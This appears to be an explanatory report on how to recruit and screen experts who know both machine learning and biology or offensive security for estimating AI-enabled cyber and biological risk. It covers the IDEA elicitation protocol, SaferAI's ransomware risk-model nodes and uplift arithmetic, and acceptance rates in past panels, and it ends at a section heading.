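# Experts fluent in both machine learning and biology or offensive security for AI risk elicitation

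## What these experts are asked to estimate

An AI risk model is a chain or network of events that leads from something an AI system can do to some harm in the world, with a number attached to each step. Many of these numbers have never been measured, so the people who build the model get them from experts through a structured procedure called expert elicitation. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, asks its experts questions of this form: if a particular coding task is the hardest that an AI system can solve, how likely is it that a cybercrime group with full access to that system could develop a certain type of malware? Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) pose this question in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and look for people with expertise in both AI and the field of the risk to answer it.

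### What the malware question demands

The coding task in the question comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to measure what an AI system can do. SaferAI has used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, so the hardest puzzle a system can solve gives a rough measure of its ability. Murray and colleagues count a task as solved if the system succeeds more than nine times in ten. They tell the experts to assume that the hypothetical system can do the easier tasks and will mostly fail on harder ones. Experts answer for about five levels of ability, and their answers form a curve on which the modellers can later place a real system.

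The expert has to judge how much an AI system that can solve a test puzzle would help someone commit a real crime, and this depends partly on knowing enough about AI to judge what else such a system could do. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pilot in which a group of cybersecurity experts were asked about five Cybench puzzles. In one of them, Unbreakable, the solver has to run Python code despite restrictions on the input. The fastest human team needed about two hours. One expert pointed out that there is a large literature on tricks of this sort and doubted that a system able to solve the puzzle could handle other, more useful jobs. Another thought that a system able to work under such tight constraints would probably help attackers broadly, both in spreading through a network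 and in evading its defences. They disagreed mostly about how far an AI system's skill carries over from one task to another, and experience of breaking into networks does not settle that.

The AI side also includes reliability and tools. Participants in the pilot wanted to know whether the system solved the puzzle once or consistently, and in one attempt or several. The nine-in-ten rule in the later method settles this. In the pilot, the criminals could also use the system in any way they liked, as a chatbot or inside "scaffolding", software that lets a model run commands and act on the results. One participant with low estimates said in early 2025 that building tools around language models was still hard, but judgments of this kind go out of date quickly.

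The rest is knowledge of attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) records what nine cybersecurity experts said about a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized firm. Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Some of the experts argued that the main barrier to entering this trade is being accepted as an affiliate of an established group, rather than technical skill. One such group, LockBit, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. A better AI system would not remove these requirements. On the step where intruders try to gain administrator rights, some experts said that success depends mostly on how the victim has set up its defences. Others replied that an AI system would let intruders move faster, which helps because the risk of detection is high at that step, though it helps less against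 automated defences. Someone who knew only machine learning would have little basis for choosing between these positions.

Some questions require knowledge of both fields. Participants in the pilot were asked how proficient the average cybercrime group is at using language models, which requires knowing both what skilled use looks like and who the criminals are. The two discussion groups disagreed partly over this. One discussion group reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical ability, so a system able to solve hard problems would help them a great deal. The other held that real malware development is messier than any puzzle, and that skill in using language models is itself rare. Murray and colleagues recorded these arguments but did not sort them by field, so the sorting here is an interpretation.

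### The same question in biology

A parallel question in biology would be how much more likely a person with some scientific training is to complete laboratory work they would otherwise be unable to complete, if they have help from an AI system that can answer a given set of hard questions about laboratory problems. An expert would use knowledge of AI to judge whether good answers to test questions carry over to weeks of open-ended advice and whether the system detects its own mistakes, and knowledge of biology to judge where such work usually fails and how much of the skill a person can acquire only by practice.

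Researchers have also approached the biological question by assuming, rather than estimating, how much AI systems improve people's abilities. Murray and colleagues describe work by Luca Righetti, who supposes that AI systems raise by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. The quantity to estimate is how much more likely this makes a harmful event, such as an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. Most of what remains to be estimated concerns attackers and disease, so knowledge of AI is needed mainly to judge whether 10 points is right.

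### Nodes, baselines and uplift

Each quantity in a risk model is a node. In SaferAI's cyber models, the nodes cover the number of groups that attempt a type of attack, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Multiplying these gives an expected yearly loss. The models also divide the chance of success by the steps of the attack.

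The baseline of a node is its value when attackers get no useful help from AI. Murray and colleagues define this as a world where any AI system the attackers have is too weak to solve even the easiest benchmark task under consideration. Uplift is the change from that baseline when attackers have a given AI system. In the pilot, the baseline for the malware step was 25%. The experts estimated 30–35% with the language models of early 2025, and 40–65% with a system that could solve the hardest benchmark tasks. The early-2025 models are now long out of date, but the figures show what form the answers take.

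Most of the probabilities are conditional, meaning that each is the chance of one event given that another has already happened. For example, the malware step assumes that the group has already got in through a deceptive email. The pilot also separated the chance that criminals gain access to the AI system's abilities, for instance by tricking it past its safeguards, from the chance that they succeed once they have that access. The experts estimated only the second, so they should not lower their estimates to allow for the AI system refusing to help.

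The table shows how the numbers combine in a small example. SaferAI drew up the baselines for three steps of a ransomware attack on a smaller firm. The values with AI are invented for illustration.

| Step, given that the previous step succeeded | Baseline, most likely value | Baseline, range | With AI (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run malicious code on the victim's machines | 50% | 20–90% | 60% |
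| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% | 75% |
| Collect confidential files | 90% | 75–95% | 90% |
| All three steps | 31.5% | | 40.5% |

The bottom row is the product of the three above it: 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.315 without AI, and 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.405 with it. Uplift over the three steps is therefore 9 percentage points. If the expert had said 70% instead of 60% for the first step with AI, the result would have been about 47%, so a ten-point disagreement at one node moves the total by almost seven points. The other nodes can matter more. If the same AI system also let each group attempt twice as many attacks, expected losses would rise to about 2.6 times the baseline, and most of the increase would come from the number of attempts.

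The table omits two features of the real models. First, SaferAI fits a probability distribution to each expert's answers, draws values from those distributions at random many times, and reports the spread of the results. Multiplying only the most likely values would ignore the width of the ranges, which is large here. The team marked the source material for all three baselines as weak. Second, SaferAI does not ask experts about uplift for a probability whose baseline is above 85%, because AI has little room to raise it. The questionnaire would therefore leave out the third step in the table.

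### How the experts give their numbers

SaferAI collects the estimates with the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2017) is the standard description and grew out of work on biosecurity and conservation.

Each expert first studies the questions and privately writes down a set of estimates. The experts then see how their answers compare with everyone else's and discuss the differences with a facilitator. The discussion is meant to bring out different readings of a question and share evidence, not to reach consensus. Afterwards each expert privately makes a second set of estimates, which may be the same as the first, and the organisers combine these second sets mathematically.

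Hemming and colleagues illustrate the value of the discussion with a question about the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, every expert but one gave a figure of 0.5 or less, and the one high estimate pulled the group's mean up to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts revised their figures and the mean fell to 0.32, compared with a true value of 0.14. This is a single example that Hemming and colleagues chose, but it shows the kind of error that discussion can catch. The malware pilot had similar errors, and its organisers dropped the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question.

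For each estimate the expert gives four values, in this order:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. the best guess
4. the expert's confidence, between 50% and 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest

The order matters because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay close to it. Beginning with the extremes makes them think about what could make the answer very low or very high. The floor is 50% because a lower figure would mean the expert thinks the truth is more likely to lie outside the range than inside it, which people rarely believe.

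Experts choose their own confidence levels, so the organisers have to rescale the ranges before comparing them. Hemming and colleagues stretch or shrink each side of the range in proportion. For example, an expert might give a lowest value of 30%, a best guess of 45% and a highest value of 66%, with 60% confidence. To convert this to an 80% confidence range, the organisers multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60. The lower end becomes 45 − 15 × 80/60 = 25%, and the upper end becomes 45 + 21 × 80/60 = 73%. The expert sees the new range and can change it in the second round.

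Hemming and colleagues recommend holding back background data until after the first round, because experts tend to stick to any figure they have seen. SaferAI departs from this guidance by supplying past rates, incident reports and similar cases at the start. Uplift has no meaning without a baseline, but showing experts one this early risks biasing their estimates towards it. In the pilot, all seven final estimates for the easiest puzzle lay between 25.5% and 30%, close to the 25% that the organisers had supplied. The data cannot show whether this reflects sound judgment about an easy puzzle or the influence of the supplied figure.

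The ransomware model for smaller firms has ten nodes and five levels of AI ability, so each expert gives up to 50 estimates, each with a written rationale, and then completes a second round.

### Who could answer

Here, a two-field expert is someone with working knowledge of machine learning and of either biology or offensive security. Offensive security is the practice of finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, usually with the owner's permission, to learn what attackers could do. A one-field expert has working knowledge of only one of the fields an estimate draws on.

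People who might fit the first description come mainly from three lines of work. Computational biologists use computer models and statistics to study living things. AI-for-science researchers build or apply machine learning models for scientific work, such as protein design. AI-focused security researchers study what AI systems can do for attackers and defenders, or how to attack the AI systems themselves. The pilot drew on AI-focused security researchers, including staff of Cisco Systems, Pattern Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute.

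None of these job titles guarantees the right knowledge. A computational biologist may never have worked at a laboratory bench. Someone who designs proteins with specialised models may know little about the general-purpose assistants an attacker would consult. A researcher who protects AI systems from tampering may never have broken into a company's network.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, makes the clearest case for insisting on two-field experts. Participants said that people with both deep knowledge of a field and enough understanding of AI development are rare, and that such people are "necessary to obtain meaningful estimates". The paper reports no vote on this judgment and no comparison between the estimates of two-field and one-field experts. The participants came from AI safety, cybersecurity, risk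 modelling and AI governance, but not biology. Four of the paper's eleven authors work at SaferAI, which already recruits people with both kinds of knowledge, so the paper is not independent support for that practice.

It is also unclear whether one person must have both kinds of knowledge. In the same paper, Jackson and colleagues report the view that narrow technical expertise and a broader understanding of how AI changes operations are often found in different places, and that this affects how to put a team together. On that view, a biologist and a machine learning researcher on the same panel might fill the gaps in each other's knowledge, provided they actually learn from each other in the discussion round. They add that practical understanding of AI systems is likely to spread. If it does, more security specialists and biologists will qualify as two-field experts without changing jobs.

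## Choosing the estimates that need both fields and defining fluency

According to Murray and colleagues, each expert needs weeks or months to make the 50 estimates in SaferAI's ransomware model for smaller firms. Many of those estimates do not require knowledge of both AI and security. An organiser can identify the ones that do by asking what would change each estimate.

### A test for sorting nodes

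Take a node and separate the facts behind it into facts about AI (what the system can do, how reliably, with what tools) and facts about the field (how small firms defend themselves, how ransomware groups divide their work). Then imagine three changes:

1. Change only the AI facts. If nothing else moves the answer, an AI specialist can give it.
2. Change only the field facts. If nothing else moves the answer, a specialist in that field can give it.
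3. Change both. If a better AI system makes a different amount of difference once the field facts have changed, the node needs knowledge of both.

Suppose a better AI system raises an intruder's chance of spreading through a network from 65% to 80% in a firm where nobody watches the security alerts. In a firm that does watch them, the same system raises the chance only from 50% to 52%, because it works by trial and error and sets off alarms. (Only the 65% comes from SaferAI's model; the rest is invented.) The increase is 15 percentage points in one firm and 2 in the other, so estimating it requires knowledge of both AI and firms. For counts and sums of money, ratios make a better comparison than differences.

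Some nodes depend on facts from both fields that do not affect each other. The organiser can split such a node, get one part from each specialist and combine the parts. Deciding which nodes need an expert fluent in both fields takes some knowledge of both, so it is safest to have one person from each field sort the nodes separately and to treat any node they disagree about as needing such an expert.

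None of the ten nodes on which SaferAI consulted its panel depends on AI facts alone. A question that does depend only on AI facts arises when the modellers place a real AI system on the curve the experts drew. One of the model's two benchmarks is BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Murray and colleagues ranked its tasks from 1 (easiest) to 47. The best system they knew of in late 2025 had solved five tasks, whose ranks (3, 5, 29, 35 and 41) add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so they treated the system as able to solve every task up to 14. Someone who runs AI evaluations can criticise this rule without knowing anything about ransomware. For instance, they might point out that the system had three tries at each task.

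The baselines depend only on facts about offensive security. To estimate how many groups carry out this type of attack, Murray and colleagues began with about 700 affiliates, the crews that rent ransomware from larger operators. They assumed that about 200 of these were skilled groups of around ten people, that 40% of those went after smaller firms, and that 40% of that subset both stole and encrypted data. They then kept 29% of the remaining groups, the approximate share of intrusions that begin with a flaw in software exposed to the internet, which left roughly ten. These steps are all open to dispute, but machine learning expertise would not improve any of them.

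### The ransomware model, node by node

The table applies the test to the ten nodes and takes its baselines from Murray and colleagues. The sorting is an interpretation of the reasons their experts gave, since SaferAI did not classify its nodes this way. The third column shows how far expected losses could rise if AI improved only that node, calculated from the most likely baseline values. Many nodes have a ceiling because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

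| Node | Baseline (range) | Most that losses could rise | Who can estimate the uplift | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 (1–40) | No fixed limit | Specialist in ransomware markets, briefed on AI | Reputation and contacts limit entry more than skill does |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75–500) | No fixed limit | Two-field expert | Depends on which working hours AI can take over and whether groups would use the time for more attacks |
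| Break in through a web application | 60% (25–90%) | 1.7 times | Two-field expert | Depends on how closely the benchmark flaws resemble those in real firms |
| Run malicious code | 50% (20–90%) | 2 times | Two-field expert | AI may help weak groups and add little for skilled ones |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% (25–90%) | 1.4 times | Two-field expert | The victim's set-up decides the result unless AI can find unknown flaws |
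| Spread through the network | 65% (50–80%) | 1.5 times | Two-field expert | Trial and error helps but can raise alarms |
| Encrypt the data | 80% (60–90%) | 1.25 times | Security specialist | Backups and detection software cause most failures |
| Victim pays | 30% (15–50%) | 1.5 times | Someone who knows AI and ransom negotiation | Skill at code may not carry over to persuasion |
| Average ransom, counting non-payers as zero | $165,000 ($50,000–400,000) | No fixed limit | Incident responder or insurer | The victim's size and policy largely set the sum |
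| Recovery cost | $650,000 ($300,000–1.5 million) | No fixed limit | Incident responder or insurer | Depends on what the victim must rebuild |

Six of the ten nodes require knowledge of both AI and another field. Limiting the elicitation to these six, at five levels of AI ability, reduces the estimates per round from 50 to 30.

The number of attempts shows how the two kinds of knowledge meet. Murray and colleagues assumed that half of all attempts fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days and a quarter take ten. The average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.25 person-days, which they rounded up to five. With six of its ten members working on attacks, a group could make six attempts a week. They halved this because a small gang would struggle to coordinate so many, which gave a capacity of about 150 a year. (The baseline of 200 also takes account of other evidence.)

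If an AI system did half of the hands-on work, the group's capacity would, by simple arithmetic, double to 300. A security specialist would object that coordination may limit the group more than technical work does. Some of SaferAI's experts also asked whether groups would want to make many more attacks, since this could draw attention. An AI specialist might reply that agents can handle some of the coordination too, so the estimate requires knowledge of both fields.

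The probability that the victim pays was among those the panel disagreed about most. One argument was that newer training methods can produce an AI system that is excellent at technical work but no better at writing. Earlier language models got most of their ability from training on huge amounts of text, so a model that was good at code was usually good at persuasion too. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. On the other side, experts pointed out that company policy often determines whether a victim pays and that the police have professional negotiators. The node needs expertise in two fields, but neither is offensive security, because a person who breaks into networks for a living may know little about any of this.

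When experts fluent in both fields have little time, they should probably estimate the number of attempts first, because that estimate needs both kinds of knowledge and has no upper limit. Murray and colleagues also found that their experts disagreed far more about counts and sums of money than about probabilities, and that the disagreement over counts and sums grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Part of this is arithmetic, because counts, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit.

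The set of estimates that need both fields changes as measurements improve. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, solved 12.5% of Cybench's tasks in 2024. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) report in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the best systems solved about 93% by July 2026, so they dropped Cybench as an indicator. They prefer a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in six of ten attempts. Because this test is so close to the real task, an expert has to guess less about what the AI system can do. The expert still has to judge how real firms differ from the simulation, which mostly requires security expertise.

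### Asking for the total instead

Some critics would skip the nodes, describe an AI system in full to cybersecurity experts, and ask them how much damage it will cause in a year. They think the largest uncertainties lie in how the parts affect one another. Criminals will attack more if attacks become more profitable, while firms will spend more on defence as losses grow and may use the same AI systems to find their own weaknesses first. Multiplying fixed numbers leaves out these effects, but an expert estimating the total may allow for them. The critics add that if experts agree on every node and still disagree about the total, they must disagree with the structure of the model, and multiplying the node estimates hides that disagreement.

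SaferAI's researchers have replied that their experts find narrow questions easier to reason about. Experts often interpret even a narrow question differently, and with a broad one each might picture a different scenario. A single total also doesn't show which step of the attack to defend. In studies from 1988 to 1996, breaking a quantity into parts led to better judgments, but those studies had nothing to do with AI, and SaferAI has not yet compared the two approaches itself.

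The critics are right that the model leaves out important reactions by attackers and defenders. But asking for the total instead would still require two-field experts, and it would make their job harder because each would have to know about criminal markets, network defence, recovery costs and AI. A sensible compromise is to ask for the node estimates first and then the total, and to discuss any large gap between that total and the one the nodes imply.

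Murray and colleagues checked their baseline against recorded ransom payments. Their figures imply that the ten groups collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. These groups have about 100 of the perhaps 3,000 people in the trade, so if everyone earned about the same, the trade would take in around $600 million a year. Recorded payments in 2024 were $813 million. The two totals are close enough to be reassuring about the baseline, but there is no similar record for AI systems that criminals have yet to use.

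### Doing the work and discussing it

Whoever identifies the nodes that need both fields still has to decide how much of each field a person must know. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. Interactional expertise usually comes from long contact with practitioners. Collins spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves and learned to talk about their research much as they did, though he could not have done the research himself.

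Estimates for breaking in, running code, gaining administrator rights and spreading through a network require contributory expertise in offensive security. SaferAI's experts disagreed about practical matters at these steps, such as how often trial and error exposes an intruder. Someone who knows about intrusions only from conversation can repeat the usual account but can't check it against cases of their own.

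On the AI side, interactional expertise is probably enough for these nodes, provided the person has also used current systems for real work. They need to know how often an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) fails on long jobs and how well a benchmark score predicts performance on other tasks, but they don't need to be able to train a model. The rise in Cybench scores suggests that this knowledge goes out of date in months rather than years. Placing a real system on the curve, however, requires contributory expertise in AI evaluation.

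A lawful panel can't include active criminals, so the best available knowledge of ransomware groups for estimating the number of attempts is interactional. Investigators and analysts who follow the groups come closest to knowing what the criminals know. Matching kinds of expertise to nodes in this way is based on reasoning, and no experiment has tested it.

A usable definition of fluency has to refer to a particular node. A person is fluent for a node if they meet three conditions:

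- They have recently done the work that the node describes, or the nearest lawful equivalent. Where nobody can have done it, they have studied closely the people who do.
- They can explain what current AI systems do well and badly at such work, and a practising AI evaluator finds the explanation sound.
- They can say how a particular change in AI would alter the result, and which facts about the field would cancel the effect.

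The last condition matters because a person can know two fields and never have connected them.

### Gaps that job titles hide

A computational biologist with no laboratory experience could judge well whether an AI system's written advice is correct, but might overestimate how much the advice helps because they have never watched a beginner follow a correct protocol and fail. The organiser can ask candidates about the last experiment they did themselves and what went wrong.

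AI-for-science researchers know biological design tools better than general-purpose language models. Anterola and colleagues draw on earlier work that distinguishes language models, which mainly make information easier to get, from design tools, which help to design the biological agents themselves. The two affect different parts of a risk model, so experience with design tools is little help in estimating what a novice gains from a chatbot or from an AI agent that plans experiments.

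A specialist in attacks on AI models often knows how to bypass a system's safeguards, but in SaferAI's questions the safeguards have already been bypassed. The estimate instead calls for experience attacking company networks.

Even an experienced network tester may have worked on the wrong kind of target. Murray and colleagues cite a survey in which 34% of medium-sized companies used two-factor authentication, compared with 87% of large ones. Someone who has tested only banks could underestimate how easily intruders move through the network of a 100-person firm.

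Anterola and colleagues argue that a biological panel needs biosecurity experts who can estimate real-world uplift from benchmark results, biological-weapons experts who can judge whether a threat scenario is realistic, and biodefence practitioners who know how well each barrier is likely to work. If they are right, a panel fluent in biology and machine learning would still lack essential knowledge.

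The objection is sound for the panel, and the sorting test offers a way to act on it. Weapons and biodefence specialists can answer the nodes that depend on their own field, and two-field experts can answer those where AI and laboratory work affect each other. Both groups should take part in the discussion round. This division will need regular review, because stages that a biodefence specialist can judge alone today may soon require knowledge of AI too. Anterola and colleagues describe the later stages of a biological attack as limited mainly by physical obstacles and hands-on skill, which AI has so far affected less, but they expect laboratory automation and design tools to weaken these barriers.

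They also point out that sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check the estimates against past cases, whereas security experts can check theirs against breach reports. A wider panel would bring in more relevant knowledge, but nobody could show directly that its estimates were better.

### Credentials are weak evidence

An organiser might prefer an official standard to their own definition. In the EU, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety and security commitments for AI developers. Companies may follow the code or show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign must have independent external evaluators test their models, unless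 they cannot appoint an "appropriately qualified evaluator". The evaluation organisation METR (2025) has published a template safety framework for developers that includes a section on qualified evaluation teams.

Being qualified to evaluate a model is useful evidence of AI knowledge, but it does not make someone suitable for a panel, because panel members judge what a criminal gang or a novice in a laboratory would achieve with the model rather than what the model can do. Membership of a well-qualified team is also weak evidence that a person knows both fields, since a team can be well qualified even if none of its members knows both.

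Requiring more detailed credentials would not necessarily help. One industry submission on a draft of the code asked to remove "overly detailed credentials" for evaluation staff, arguing that diverse expertise is valuable in designing and running evaluations. The point has some force for panels, even though companies have an obvious interest in lighter rules, because a degree requirement would exclude a skilled, self-taught network tester.

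Research on other kinds of experts also gives reason for caution. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) ran six workshops with 123 people from medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. Participants briefly described their backgrounds, then rated from 0 to 10 how well they expected themselves and one another to do on a set of factual questions. They answered five to ten questions from their own field, for which the organisers knew the true values, then discussed their answers as a group and answered again.

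The participants largely agreed about who the best experts were. Their self-ratings correlated strongly with their colleagues' ratings of them (0.68 to 0.94), and people with more years of experience received higher ratings. But these ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Burgman and colleagues correlated people's ratings with the size of their errors, so a negative correlation means that highly rated people were more accurate. The correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before the discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, and none was statistically significant.

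These results don't rule out a weak link between status and accuracy, because the groups were small. With 20 people, a correlation must reach about 0.444 to be significant, and one workshop of that size fell just short at −0.441. Five of the six correlations after discussion were negative, meaning that higher-status experts tended to be more accurate, and the simple average was −0.21. If that figure is close to the truth, status explains less than 5% of the variation in accuracy between people, and an organiser would gain very little by picking the most eminent candidates.

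Experience may also help more once people understand the question. In the workshop on frog biology, the more highly rated participants did slightly worse than the others at first but better after the discussion, largely because several of the most experienced people improved a lot. Average accuracy rose after discussion in every workshop. The group's average answer was then about as accurate as its most highly regarded member's, or more accurate, with one narrow exception.

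The study is a limited guide to AI panels. Nearly all the participants had relevant training, so we can learn little from the results about people who lack a field altogether, and the questions were about facts that somebody had already measured. Burgman and colleagues note that experts improve most when they get quick and clear feedback, as weather forecasters do. People who estimate AI uplift get almost none, so there is no reason to expect their status to be a better guide to how well they estimate.

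*Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* describes mixed evidence on whether the usual marks of expertise are associated with good judgment, and warns that choosing people by those marks often favours older men. In *What is an expert?*, Caley, O'Leary and colleagues (2013) combined many factors into a single measure of expertise, using taxonomists as their example. Considering several factors is better than relying on one, but for an AI panel a single score could hide that a person is strong in one field and knows nothing about the other.

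### A screening form

The form below asks for evidence of recent work and reasoning instead of credentials. The organiser sends it with the exact wording of the nodes. The time limits are judgments, and the organiser can adjust them. The candidate in the last column is invented.

| Question | What counts as a pass | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| What work have you done in the past three years that resembles this step, and on what kind of target? | A report, reference or other record of work on a similar target | Has tested the networks of 14 firms with 50 to 300 staff and supplies two reports with the names removed. **Pass** |
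| What real task have you given an AI agent in the past six months, and where did it fail? | A specific task and a specific failure | Uses an agent to adapt test scripts. Last month it kept repeating a failed command and set off the client's alarms. **Pass** |
| Here is a benchmark task. What else could a system that solves it do, and what might it still be unable to do? | An AI evaluator who does not know the candidate's name finds the answer sound | The evaluator finds the answer sound but says it reads too much into a single success. **Pass, with a briefing on reliability** |
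| Which change in AI would most alter your estimate, and which fact about the target would cancel the effect? | A clear link between the two | "An agent that could explore quietly would help a lot, unless someone reads the alerts at night." **Pass** |
| Which of these nodes should someone else answer? | A reasoned answer, which the organiser compares with the record of work | "Whether the victim pays. I have never seen a negotiation." **Decline that node** |

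The organiser should decide separately for each node. This candidate can estimate the chances of breaking in, running code, gaining administrator rights and spreading through the network, but should work with someone who follows ransomware groups to estimate the number of attempts. The form covers only knowledge, so the organiser has to record financial ties separately and use calibration questions, whose answers are known, to test the accuracy of the candidate's judgments.

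## How scarce such experts are and how many accept

SaferAI and the Forecasting Research Institute have both published how many specialists they recruited for such exercises. These figures are better evidence of how willing people are to take part than of how many suitable people exist.

### Three recruitment records

For the malware pilot, Murray and colleagues invited 20 people for their expertise in both AI and cybersecurity, and 11 accepted. Two of the 11 had to withdraw for personal reasons. The other nine, including a co-author, attended the two-hour workshop, but two left after the first hour. The remaining seven answered every question, but the organisers dropped the answers of two who had misread what was asked, which left five complete, usable sets of estimates.

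The table of raw estimates in the paper's appendix has five complete sets of answers. It lists seven people, but two have no answers after the second of the five puzzles. The organisers had probably already removed the two people who misread the question, leaving the five who finished and the two who left early. The table might instead list the seven who stayed, with some of the dropped answers left blank. For the last three puzzles, one discussion group had three members and the other had two.

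For the later ransomware study, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine accepted, and all nine gave two rounds of estimates. Murray and colleagues picked the 43 because they had an established record in cybersecurity or had taken part in similar studies. Knowledge of AI was not a criterion, so nine in 43 is an acceptance rate for security experts in general, although some of the nine may well have had that knowledge.

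The closest data for biology come from a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament's 80 experts included 14 specialists in biological risk, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up the results on that topic with the institute. Two of the specialists worked in computational biology and six, the largest group, in health security. Eight of the 14 were graduate students. Seven of the 14 completed the final survey, compared with 73 of the 89 superforecasters (people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests).

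Williams warns against treating the 14 as representative because the institute recruited partly through organisations concerned with existential risk. None of them appears in the write-up as a machine learning specialist, and a computational biologist may or may not know machine learning, so possibly none of the 14 is an expert in both fields.

| Exercise | Approached | Agreed to take part | Finished | Chosen for knowledge of both fields? |
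|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI pilot | 20 | 11 | 7, of whom 5 gave usable answers | Yes |
| SaferAI ransomware study | 43 | 9 | 9 | No, for cybersecurity |
| 2022 tournament, biological risk | Advertising and outreach | 14 | 7 (final survey) | No |

### Refusal and scarcity

A low acceptance rate does not prove that experts are scarce. People turn down invitations because they are busy, the fee is too small or their employer objects, so a field with thousands of qualified people could still produce nine acceptances in 43. The rate can also be high when experts are scarce, as it would be if only 20 people in the world were qualified and 11 of them agreed.

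In SaferAI's two studies, the people picked for knowledge of both fields accepted more than twice as often (55%) as those picked for cybersecurity alone (21%). If scarcer experts were more likely to refuse, we would expect the opposite. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance, but the studies differed in several ways. The pilot took two hours and paid $200 to anyone who could accept money, while the later study took weeks or months. People who already work on AI and security may also find the question more interesting. Two studies are too few to separate these explanations.

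Three of the pilot's nine participants co-wrote the later paper, as did two people who had commented on the pilot's workshop design. This overlap could be because the pool of experts is small, or because the team went back to people it knew and trusted.

### The work behind an acceptance

Each expert in the ransomware study gives 200 numbers in the first round, four for each of 50 estimates, and up to 200 more in the second, plus written rationales. In the pilot, each expert gave ten numbers, an initial and a revised one for each of five puzzles.

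The pilot allowed 15 minutes for each puzzle: seven and a half to read the material and make a first estimate, five for discussion, and two and a half to revise. At that pace, 50 estimates would take 12.5 hours. The work would probably take much longer, because each estimate now needs four values instead of one and the pilot's organisers listed the short deliberation time as a weakness. At the pilot's rate of $100 an hour, 12.5 hours would cost $1,250 per expert, or $11,250 for a panel of nine.

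A questionnaire this long may also affect the quality of the answers. Murray and colleagues found that one expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it. Another gave the same answer at all five levels of AI ability for one node. Fatigue could explain both, though the second expert may have thought that better AI would make no further difference to that node.

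An organiser could reduce each expert's work by dividing the nodes among the experts. Murray and colleagues use the same experts for the whole model, because estimating some of the quantities helps a person estimate the others. Their simulation also relies on this, since each run picks one expert at random and draws every value from that expert's answers. An expert who expects AI to help attackers a lot at one step will often expect the same at other steps, and drawing from one expert at a time preserves this correlation. If different people answered different nodes, the simulation would combine one person's high estimates with another's low ones. The extremes would partly cancel out, and the final range would probably be too narrow.

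Asking two-field experts only about the six nodes that need both kinds of knowledge would also break the connection between those six and the other four. The time saved is probably worth that loss when the alternative is a panel of three or four people, but the organiser should then test how much the final range changes if the estimates are correlated.

### How many invitations a panel needs

If nine in 43 invited experts accept, an organiser has to send about 48 invitations to get ten acceptances on average (10 ÷ (9/43) = 47.8), and would still have a more than 40% chance of getting fewer than ten. Sending about 65 invitations would give a 90% chance of getting at least ten. These estimates assume that people decide independently and that the true acceptance rate is 21%.

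The acceptance rate is uncertain because it comes from only 43 invitations. Its 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 35%, so recruiting ten experts could take between 29 and 88 invitations on average.

The pilot had a better acceptance rate but lost more people afterwards, and ended with five usable sets of estimates from 20 invitations. At that rate, ten usable sets would take 40 invitations, which is similar to the earlier figure.

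Screening experts for AI knowledge raises these numbers. The table starts from the later study's acceptance rate and shows the effect if some of the security experts who accept know too little about AI to qualify. The shares are invented because SaferAI did not test its experts' knowledge of AI in this way.

| Share of acceptors who qualify as two-field experts | Invitations needed, on average, to seat ten |
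|---|---|
| All | 48 |
| Half | 96 |
| A third | 144 |

An organiser can avoid some of this by checking candidates' published work before inviting them, as SaferAI presumably did for the pilot. This shortens the list of people to invite, and the number who accept depends on the length of that list.

The shortage is worse for a project with several risk models. SaferAI built nine cyber models but used a human panel for only one. Giving each model its own panel of nine people would require 81 experts and, at the same rate, 387 invitations. SaferAI instead produced estimates at that scale with simulated experts, which are language models prompted to answer in the role of an expert.

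### How large the pool might be

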